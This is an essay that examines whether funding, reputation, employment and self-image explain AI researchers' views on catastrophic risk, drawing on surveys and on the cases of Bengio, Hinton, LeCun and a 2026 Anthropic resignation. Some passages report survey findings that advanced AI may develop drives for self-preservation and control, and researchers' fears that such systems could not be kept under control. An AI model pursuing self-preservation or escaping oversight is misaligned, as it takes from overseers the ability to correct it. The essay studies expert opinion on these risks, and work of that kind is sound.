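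From 2023, university researchers could apply for grants from a $20 million programme on the safety of machine learning systems, funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Federal priorities then shifted under the Trump administration, in different directions for different kinds of AI harm. In April 2025 the NSF announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation. In July the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for new federal work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems and their robustness to attack, all of which are standard topics for safety researchers.

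The administration also asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, while sparing AI. Congress refused and in January 2026 settled on about $8.75 billion. American professors who wanted to study how to keep AI under control therefore had less reason to worry about funding than most of their colleagues, and far less than those who studied fake news.

Money meant specifically for safety has grown too. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. That July the UK government's AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research, at first worth £15 million. These sums are small beside general AI funding, but they are large for a professor with four students to pay. (Whether such money also gives people a motive to be alarmed is a fair question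 about safety researchers.)

A researcher at a frontier company thought academics would lose funding for talking about an intelligence explosion. That risk had already shrunk by the time of the interview, because other funders were paying professors to work on the subject, though a company sponsor or a panel of sceptical reviewers might still dislike it. The new funding makes little difference to a specialist in medical imaging, who has no use for an alignment grant and hears about catastrophic risk no more often than before.

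### Whether learning about the risk makes researchers worry

If academic incentives work mainly by limiting researchers' exposure to AI risk as a subject, they can explain low concern only if hearing more about it would make people worry. Two surveys found that people more familiar with the subject were also more concerned. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. Field's survey of 111 experts found the same pattern, measuring familiarity by knowledge of technical terms.

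Field asked respondents how well they knew four AI safety terms, including "scalable oversight", which covers ways of supervising AI systems that have become more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

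That last correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The safety researchers in the sample may explain part of the correlation, since their job requires them to know the terms and they were by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. The percentages suggest there were only about eight of them, but eight people at one end of both scales can noticeably shift a correlation this weak.

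Field suspects that unfamiliarity causes much of the scepticism, but people who are already worried may also seek out more to read, and there is good evidence that they do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of a 2026 event on the subject at Harvard asked the audience nearly the same extinction question that Grace had put to AI researchers. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The audience weren't all AI researchers, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. Even so, a gap that large must owe a lot to who chose to attend.

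There is less evidence that exposure raises concern. Bengio read a whole book by Stuart Russell and carried on as before. Field ran a small experiment that gave each respondent one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as the comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't discuss extinction. Respondents became very slightly more concerned after reading, but the change could have been chance, and the readings didn't clearly differ in their effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, so each reading had about 22 readers, who spent less than five minutes on it, and the experiment could have detected little besides a large effect.

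In a longer, fairer trial, a large computer science department could randomly assign half of its new doctoral students to a term-long course on catastrophic risk that includes the best objections, then question both groups again two years later. Because the students wouldn't have chosen the course, their earlier worries couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

Familiarity with AI safety terms is also a poor measure of familiarity with the ideas. Most of Field's respondents hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term means. Many researchers had evidently learned the idea or worked it out without reading the literature that named it.

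Respondents were also less clearly split into two camps than the public argument suggests. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. That is a reasonable position, since someone can take a danger seriously and still think it is exaggerated.

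Among respondents familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% still expected future AI systems to be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. More reading is unlikely to change the minds of that 29%, and a university's silence on the subject can't be why they hold that view.

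## Rejecting risk claims to protect the field's reputation

A professor with tenure and tolerant colleagues may still want people to stop talking about catastrophic AI risk, because everyone in a field shares its reputation. If the public sees AI as dangerous, or as a subject for cranks, a researcher who uses it to predict crop yields may find it harder to get a grant. If she calls catastrophic risk science fiction, she is protecting her whole field as well as her own career. Company rules on speech mostly explain silence, but this motive could explain open scorn, because staying silent doesn't improve a field's image.

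### Gieryn and the phrenologists

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term boundary-work for the way scientists publicly describe science to set it apart from other activities. Philosophers had long tried to define the difference between science and non-science. Gieryn instead asked what scientists gain by drawing the line where they do.

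One of his cases is the dispute over phrenology in early 1800s Edinburgh. Phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls, and George Combe, one of the most prominent in the city, was popularly regarded as a scientist. Anatomists and their allies said that Combe's religious ambitions spoiled his objectivity, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to the public because experts wouldn't support him. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments that contradicted one of Combe's claims about the brain, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an "exact" one. Edinburgh University refused him a chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science wouldn't let him form a phrenology section.

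The anatomists stood to lose authority and jobs if Combe's phrenology won acceptance. They were also right that nobody can read character from bumps on a skull.

According to Gieryn, boundary-work serves three purposes. Scientists use it to expand their authority into areas that others claim, as the physicist John Tyndall did against the Victorian clergy. They use it to expel rivals with labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur", as happened to Combe. And they use it to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders for any harm. In 1982, for example, a National Academy of Sciences panel argued that university research had contributed very little to Soviet military technology, and that the government should therefore not restrict such research.

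Gieryn doesn't accuse any of these people of "bad faith". Tyndall called science practical when arguing against clergymen and pure when arguing against engineers. Both descriptions are true, and his interests affected which one he chose. A machine learning researcher could do the same by truthfully telling a reporter that films have shaped public fears of AI, while leaving out that some of her colleagues also fear it.

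### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI asked the panel to report on the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering.

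In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said the society would have had to make a statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. He added that "technologists are replacing religion", with ideas that reminded him of the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. Tyndall had also contrasted science with religion. Horvitz was trying to expand AI researchers' authority. Novelists and futurists had been telling the public what AI would lead to, and he wanted researchers to answer the question instead.

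*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel's interim report, records overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested "outreach and communication" about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", along with educating people about AI's promise. But the panel thought more research would be valuable on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the hundred-year study's roots to the panel.

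### Hawking, Musk and Bostrom

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that AI might end humanity, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines much cleverer than people could be catastrophic. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Vassilis Galanos (2019) calls such commentators "expanding experts", undoubted experts in one field who speak with authority about another. Galanos traced their statements between 2014 and 2018 through the press and into policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

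AI researchers were understandably annoyed. Someone who had spent 20 years on machine translation might well resent a cosmologist explaining the field to Parliament. Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the 2009 panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Inverse that a question on the subject was like "putting a red cloth in front of a bull".

Some researchers went further and objected to outsiders deciding that the field needed regulation, a clear case of protecting its autonomy. Macdonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* quotes an AI expert who conceded that nobody could rule out the threat for all time. But the expert said the last thing the field needed was for people with "no real knowledge of AI" to decide that it needed regulating before their "comic-book fantasies" came true.

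A January 2017 report to the Pentagon attributed fears about AI to work outside the field's mainstream. Slashdot's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes its claim that the fears came from "dire predictions about one small area of research", artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is the attempt to build machines that think and act like a person. The report considered AGI far more visible than its size or success deserved. It in effect expelled AGI researchers from the field as rivals, although they were also AI researchers.

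Some AI researchers were worried about AI risk themselves, so the debate was never simply between informed insiders and frightened outsiders. In May 2014, Hawking published his best-known article on AI with three co-authors, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to a list of unworried experts by listing prominent AI researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers. Neither list can show what most researchers think, but the second shows that the worry hadn't come only from amateurs.

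### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a poll, which he published in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI had sent one anonymous question that March to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions, and 80 replied. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it.

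| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that the experts saw no threat.

Russell was one of the 67.5%. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. A person can think superintelligence is 40 years away and still fear it, as Russell did, and the argument in Bostrom's book didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Dafoe and Russell noted that the same numbers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

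They also cited Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. But only 29 replied, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people, and a bad outcome need not be catastrophic. Bostrom's survey included a question about harm and the other poll did not, but neither could show what experts in general thought about catastrophic risk.

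Etzioni's article promised the opinion of "the people who should really know". Hamilton had appealed to experts in the same way in Edinburgh, when he challenged Combe to name a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe argued that the experts were prejudiced, whereas Bostrom's defenders could name an expert who shared his concern. The article also quoted abuse of Bostrom from the fellows, one of whom called him a "professional scare monger", as BioEdge reported. In November Etzioni apologised for having repeated a comparison with Donald Trump, but he stood by his main point, that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. That is a good principle, but he had broken it by using data on when the fellows expected superintelligence to draw a conclusion about whether it would be dangerous.

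### What researchers say about hype

Many AI researchers have a legitimate reason to distrust hype of any kind. Funders have cut off money for AI more than once after researchers promised too much, in periods known as "AI winters". For the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mainly about how they saw their field, its promises and its funding. They said hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than it could deliver. But many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding.

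This suggests a double standard. If researchers objected to exaggeration itself, they would object as much to a grant proposal that promises to transform medicine as to a newspaper story about extinction. Attacking only the story is what one would expect if they were protecting their funding. However, the interviewees did describe both as a problem, and slightly inflating a grant proposal is less serious than falsely predicting doom.

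In an undated talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos adds that the pressure differed between branches of the field. Researchers in symbolic AI, who program machines with explicit rules and logic, remembered the AI winters and often criticised talk of existential risk. Specialists in neural networks, the method behind today's systems, had for years avoided the label "AI", partly for fear of raising unrealistic expectations. Memories of symbolic AI's failures and lost funding can't fully explain the dismissal of risk, because LeCun, who also dismisses it, is a neural network pioneer.

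### Baum's two kinds of scepticism

Seth Baum's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from politicised scepticism, which is doubt expressed in public to achieve something else. A single statement can have both aims, and the doubt may be correct whatever its aim.

Baum described two motives for politicised scepticism. One is to protect profits by persuading governments that a product's dangers are too uncertain to regulate, as tobacco companies did with cancer. The other is to protect a field's reputation and funding. Baum thought the second was less common and less well documented, but expected it to affect academics with no ties to industry, who are especially persuasive because they seem to have nothing to gain.

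Baum found only hints that researchers professed scepticism to protect the field. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and they mostly weren't attacking the scholars who disagreed with them. (Baum treated the Trump comparison as an exception because Etzioni apologised for it.) The evidence about academics was mainly the field's history of broken promises and lost funding, plus a 2018 essay that mocked fears of superintelligence and invited readers to "marvel" at the skill of AI specialists. This is weak evidence of motive, so Baum wrote only that some researchers "appear" to profess scepticism for the field's sake. Baum also doubted that the motive was strong at the time, because AI was booming on real achievements and its researchers had plenty of work.

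In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Baum had looked for this kind of expensive campaign and not found one. But a campaign against regulation can argue about jobs or competition with China without mentioning extinction or casting doubt on superintelligence. Evidence about the other motive has improved much less, and is still mostly that sceptics had something to gain.

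### A Nobel laureate and the nanobots

In nanotechnology, a scientist's concern for his field's funding is on record. K. Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in a 1986 book about "assemblers", tiny devices that would build things molecule by molecule. He thought assemblers could bring enormous wealth, but that ones able to copy themselves might threaten life on Earth. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, campaigned for a national nanotechnology programme and said that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), by the journalist Rudy Baum, introduces the letters the two men exchanged in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

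Smalley had real scientific objections. He argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that they would be too fat and too sticky to do it. If the assembler used something like an enzyme instead, he said, it would need water and so could not make steel or silicon. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and positioned whole reactive molecules mechanically.

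Smalley also worried about money and public opinion. According to Rudy Baum, Smalley believed that speculation about nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support for it. Drexler quoted him as saying, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology." Smalley's last letter ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children". The New Atlantis complained that Smalley had abandoned scientific reasoning for emotion, which is a little unfair because most of the letter is about chemistry.

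*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that Drexler and Smalley were both doing boundary-work, and that the magazine helped reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to a dispute between two opposed camps. According to The New Atlantis, Congress had wanted some federal funding to go to Drexler's kind of manufacturing, but virtually all the money went to Smalley's side, for more ordinary research on very small structures.

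The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing would achieve, and favoured funding experiments to help find out. Smalley therefore had reason to doubt Drexler's claims, but less reason to be certain they were wrong. His worry about public support may explain some of the excess certainty, even though his chemical objections were sincere. The same could be true of an AI researcher who has good reasons to think catastrophe unlikely but tells the public that it is absurd.

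### When superintelligence became the official aim

Drexler's vision stayed on the margins of nanotechnology, but in AI the people with the grand vision ended up with most of the money. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* notes that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft AI have publicly said they intend to build superintelligence. In 2009, talk of superhuman machines threatened to make AI researchers look foolish. Now, a researcher who calls them science fiction while working at a company that is raising billions to build them is contradicting their employer's business plan.

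For researchers at AI companies, the incentive has partly reversed, although they can still gain by saying that superintelligence will be safe, as LeCun did at Meta. University researchers still have a reason to distance themselves from claims about superintelligence, because if the frontier companies fail to deliver, funders may blame the whole field, as they did in earlier AI winters. But academics now have to distance themselves from the richest companies in AI as well as from philosophers and film directors.

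Much recent boundary-work follows this new line. In *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that researchers don't agree on what AGI means, that pursuing it encourages bad science, and that the field should choose more specific goals and let more people help choose them. Their proposal would take authority over the field's direction away from the companies. The paper doesn't deny catastrophic risk, and someone terrified of AGI could agree with nearly all of it.

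Another AAAI presidential panel, which reported in March 2025, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Most (76%) thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Of those who answered the questions on hype, 79% said public perceptions of AI's abilities didn't match reality. In 2009 the society had worried about novelists and futurists, but by 2025 companies were making many of the boldest claims. Academics who think these claims are inflated will naturally discount warnings that rest on the same forecasts. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, which weakens this reason for discounting the warnings.

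In September 2026 Andrew Ng dismissed extinction warnings as science fiction, drawing the older line almost in Gieryn's own terms. Ng has a field and several businesses to protect, but Meredith Whittaker and Dejan Grba, who have no obvious reason to defend AI's reputation, say similar things. In a 2023 article reposted by the Living Library, Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, compared such warnings to ghost stories, while Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the subject "an absurd use of our time". *Insidious Imaginaries*, by the artist and scholar Grba (2025), treats existential risk studies alongside science fiction and blames bold claims about AI partly on opportunism. If critics of the industry are as scornful as its executives, wanting to protect the field can't be necessary for scorn, though it may make scorn more common.

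### When "unscientific" is a fair description

Boundary-work can be correct even when it is self-interested. The Edinburgh anatomists had selfish reasons to call phrenology unscientific, but they were right. An AI researcher in 2009 could fairly have said that predictions about superhuman machines were speculative, because nobody had a system on which to test them. But a claim can be poorly supported and still be true. A danger that nobody can yet measure may still be large, so the lack of a test doesn't justify concluding that it won't happen.

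Since a critic can be self-interested and right, the best evidence of reputation defence is in how they argue. Four questions help to tell it apart from ordinary scientific criticism:

- Does the critic answer the argument that informed proponents actually make?
- Does the critic hold hopeful forecasts to the same standard as frightening ones?
- Does the critic's view change when the evidence does?
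- Does the critic tell the public the same thing as colleagues?

The 2009 panel was fairly even-handed, as sceptical of Ray Kurzweil's technological utopia as of catastrophe. Its members expected great benefits in medicine, transport and education, but these predictions were much more modest than Kurzweil's.

It does worse on the first. The members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and the subgroup wanted to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but Horvitz and Selman never say what the rationale was. They come closest when they mention that AI scientists found the field's progress somewhat disappointing. They also say that technical work would help people understand how likely an intelligence explosion is, so the subgroup was proposing to tell the public it was unlikely before the research it recommended had been done. Ordinary scientific caution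 would have put the research first, and this is the best sign in the report of a wish to reassure.

In later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that warnings about AI risk had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years on, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. This is what we would expect if they were following the evidence. But the same success also made the field richer and more respected, so its members had less to fear from being associated with wild ideas. Either the new evidence or the weaker incentive to dismiss the warnings could have changed their minds.

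Only one member's answer to the fourth question is known. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that suggested the outreach, later said that many people had supported its wording. He thought that nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction within a few decades, and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." The interim report does not mention that the chair disagreed. A committee report always leaves out some of what its members think, and McAllester wasn't hiding his opinion, since he was willing to let others repeat it. But anyone who relied on the published summary would have thought the experts were more united, and more comfortable, than they were.

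## Researchers who changed employer or changed their minds

Some of the best-known changes of mind about catastrophic risk came around 2023, when the evidence and the field's incentives were both changing, so either could have been the cause. An individual researcher's history can sometimes show which. Her job and shares can't explain a change of view that happened while both stayed the same, but they might explain one that came a year after she left a company.

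Four researchers have left enough of a public record to try this. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award. Jacob Coxon, then 27, was almost unknown until he resigned from Anthropic.

| Researcher | Change of job | Change of view | Change in public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | None, kept his university post | Winter and spring 2023 | Spring 2023 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google, May 2023 | Before he left | When he left |
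| Yann LeCun | Joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013, left in late 2025 | None visible | None |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic, September 2026 | Before he left, date unknown | The day he left |

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio has taught at the Université de Montréal since 1993. In 2016 he co-founded the company Element AI, which the software firm ServiceNow bought in 2020. He read Stuart Russell's argument for concern in 2019 but, in his own words, went on "looking the other way". He was working on AI's other effects on society in those years. He lists work on a declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and on an international working group on the same subject from 2020 to 2022. He wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons, but thought loss of control would deserve attention only in a distant future.

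When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and took those he found as a sign that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Motivated reasoning could explain this reaction, but a good scientist would also look for failures in a new system. Within a month or two, he was less reassured by the failures and more impressed by what it could do. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned visibly better, and he thought its makers had probably achieved this with more computing power and data, without any new principle. He had spent over two years on his own method for closing the remaining gap to deliberate reasoning, so he had some idea of how soon somebody might close it. He signed an open letter asking for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. As he read more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

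Yoshua Bengio held the same university post in 2023 as in 2019, and he already knew Russell's argument. The main change was in what AI systems could do. The timing of his change of mind fits ChatGPT much better than it fits an incentive explanation in which his judgement slowly recovered after Element AI was sold. Incentives might still explain why Russell's book hadn't been enough to persuade him.

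### Self-image as a motive

Bengio himself points to self-image as the incentive. In the BBC interview behind the mistaken "lost" headline, he described how hard it is emotionally when "you've built your career, your identity around the idea of bringing something useful". He had to question the value of his own work to accept that AI might be catastrophic. He suggests the same difficulty helps explain why capable, well-meaning colleagues disagree so strongly about the danger.

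Self-image is harder to test as a motive than money, because no contract or share register records it and a researcher can't get rid of it by resigning. It should also weigh most on the people who contributed most, since they would have the most to regret. The evidence counts against that prediction. Two of the three Turing Award winners are among the most alarmed people in the field, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, highly cited researchers were about as likely as other respondents to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

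A deeper problem is that the same motive can push people either way. A surgeon who learns that an operation he has performed for 20 years may harm patients might refuse to believe it, because he thinks of himself as someone who heals people. He might also become the operation's fiercest critic, for the same reason. If self-image can explain LeCun's dismissal of AI risk, it could also explain Bengio's alarm. Bengio more or less accepts this. He writes that biases probably still affect his thinking, and asks people with strong positions on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

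He also writes that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away, and he mentions a 20-month-old grandchild. If he is being candid, he holds a belief he would rather not hold. This is some evidence against wishful thinking, though the belief could still be false.

### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it paid $44 million for a small company he had started with two students. He was already uneasy in November 2015, when *The New Yorker* quoted him in a profile of Nick Bostrom. He didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, but he doubted that less intelligent things could control more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he carried on with the research, Hinton, who was still working for Google, admitted that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Accounts of salaries and grants leave out this incentive.

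Hinton left Google in May 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that he left specifically to speak freely about risk. Hinton told *The New York Times* that he used to think general AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. His belief had therefore changed while Google was still paying him. He has since put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

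On the day the interview appeared, Hinton denied on Twitter that he had left Google to criticise it. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had acted very responsibly. He didn't describe a gag or a threat, and seems to have held back out of consideration for his employer. This is a mild form of filtered speech that no contract would reveal. His case fits filtered speech better than motivated reasoning, because his estimate had already changed before he left, whereas his statements changed when he left. He was also 75 and said he was getting too old for technical work, so he might have retired that year anyway.

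Hinton still had a financial interest in AI after he left Google. At a conference that same week, he said he would keep his investment in Cohere, whose chief executive has called talk of extinction an absurd use of time. If governments acted on his warnings, Hinton could lose money.

### LeCun before and after Meta

LeCun joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013 and kept his professorship at New York University. The public argument about superintelligence took off the following year, so nearly everything he is known for saying about it came after he joined, and it is hard to tell whether the job changed his view. His view certainly stayed steady while he was there. In a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines won't have it unless people build it in. In 2023 he called the idea that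 AI poses a grave threat ridiculous.

LeCun has answered the charge of self-interest by accusing the leaders of rival companies of it. In October 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, wrote on Twitter that nobody could refute the arguments for concern with snark and corporate lobbying. LeCun replied that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were doing "massive corporate lobbying", and that people like Tegmark were helping those who wanted to ban open AI research. He may have been right about his rivals, but he still had a conflict of interest, because Meta was giving its models away at the time and such a ban would have hurt it.

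LeCun sounded no different after he left Meta in late 2025, which suggests that the company had not been filtering his speech. In April 2026 he said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect jobs, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). The next month he called chief executives who hype job losses "extremely destructive" (Angelo 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). These remarks were about employment, but by October he was saying much the same about extinction. Arthur Samuel's opinion also did not change after he left IBM.

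LeCun's departure is a poor test of motivated reasoning, however, because he went straight into another AI business. *Yann LeCun Raised $1 Billion* reports that investors backed his bet that large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are a dead end. His company's value depends on his being right. His belief about language models also makes today's warnings look misplaced, because a system that can't get much smarter is less likely to take over the world.

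In this case the belief probably led to the business. LeCun had said for years that language models would not lead to anything interesting, which was inconvenient for Meta while it was spending heavily on them. His investors chose him because he already held that opinion. This resembles selection, but in a survey it would look the same as if a salary had changed his mind. LeCun still expects some other kind of machine to surpass people, and his claim that engineers will be able to control it suits both Meta and his new company.

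### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had come to Anthropic from OpenAI, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff had done so but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

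In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected it to happen because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He was mostly making a forecast about incentives, although headlines called him a whistleblower.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, by his own account, and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios. Axios gave no figure for what he lost, but it was probably a lot, because Anthropic was then preparing a stock-market listing at a valuation that Nolan put at close to $2 trillion. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether, which would cost him future pay too.

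Michael I. Jordan's complaint that people who resign with a warning already have their stock options is therefore half right about Coxon. He gave up his Anthropic shares but still holds shares in OpenAI. (Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked OpenAI shares he had already earned.)

Huamani (2026) reports that some sceptics treat warnings from AI companies as promotion, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Coxon denied that this was a marketing stunt. Talk of AI's power might conceivably raise the value of his OpenAI shares, but someone trying to raise it would be unlikely to ask for a ban on better models.

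Critics also looked into how the story spread. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo records that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before the posts went up, and that three accounts concerned with AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. Others pointed to the money behind AI safety fellowships. The blogger attributes the timing to an ordinary press embargo and considers the funding claims poorly supported. Even if the publicity was arranged, that would not show that the researcher was insincere. The complaint about the researcher's short time at Anthropic is stronger. Some critics put it at six weeks, and even four months is not long to learn what a company's staff really think.

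Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is a useful witness to Coxon's sincerity because he thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing. He also had a strong incentive to say that Coxon was faking, since he supports freely available models and fears that the alarm will lead to restrictions on them. He suspects that Coxon told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, but he says Coxon acted "genuinely and with good intentions" and that a substantial group of frontier company employees hold similar views.

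Coxon's colleagues also backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Samuel Marks, another team leader there, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own the most shares, so if Marks is right, concern at Anthropic tends to rise with shareholding, the opposite of what the salary explanation predicts. This could be a selection effect, since early recruits may have joined because they were already worried. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

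The timing suggests that Coxon held back his views while he was employed. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he first spoke publicly about his fears on the day he left. Yet Hubinger and Marks said similar things within about a day and kept their jobs. paddo borrows the term "preference cascade" for this, where people who have hidden an opinion reveal it once somebody else has gone first. That may be true of a few of those who spoke up, but more than a thousand frontier company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so the opinion was not very well hidden. Coxon may have had no reason to post before he had something to announce.

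### Why famous cases mislead

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", reached about 6 million. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 1 million. Lichtenberg thinks much of the difference lay in the audience, since American opinion had turned against data centres that spring. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible as people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right or how many researchers agree with him.

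Publicized departures are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 500 researchers leave a company in a year, of whom five publish a warning and 20 have privately decided that the danger is exaggerated. Newspapers would report the five who became alarmed and none of the 20, because people rarely announce that they have become less worried. Even alarmed researchers may have other reasons to leave. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in the same week that Sharma left Anthropic, and her complaint was about advertising in ChatGPT.

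The date of a public statement can also mislead. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in late 2024 but announced it only in January 2025, when he called the race to human-level AI a "very risky gamble", according to Fortune (2025). Someone who dated his concern from the post would place it after his departure, although he had worked on safety at the company for years. People also remember their own histories as neater than they were. Bengio's essay is more reliable than most such accounts because he wrote it within months of changing his mind and it doesn't flatter him.

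Bengio's history shows that a researcher whose career depends on AI can come to see it as dangerous, and LeCun's shows that a researcher can leave a large company and remain just as scornful of AI risk. Neither case shows how common such outcomes are. All three Turing Award winners also had money, fame and job security long before 2023, and an engineer with a mortgage and a work visa may respond differently to incentives.

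### A panel study of ordinary researchers

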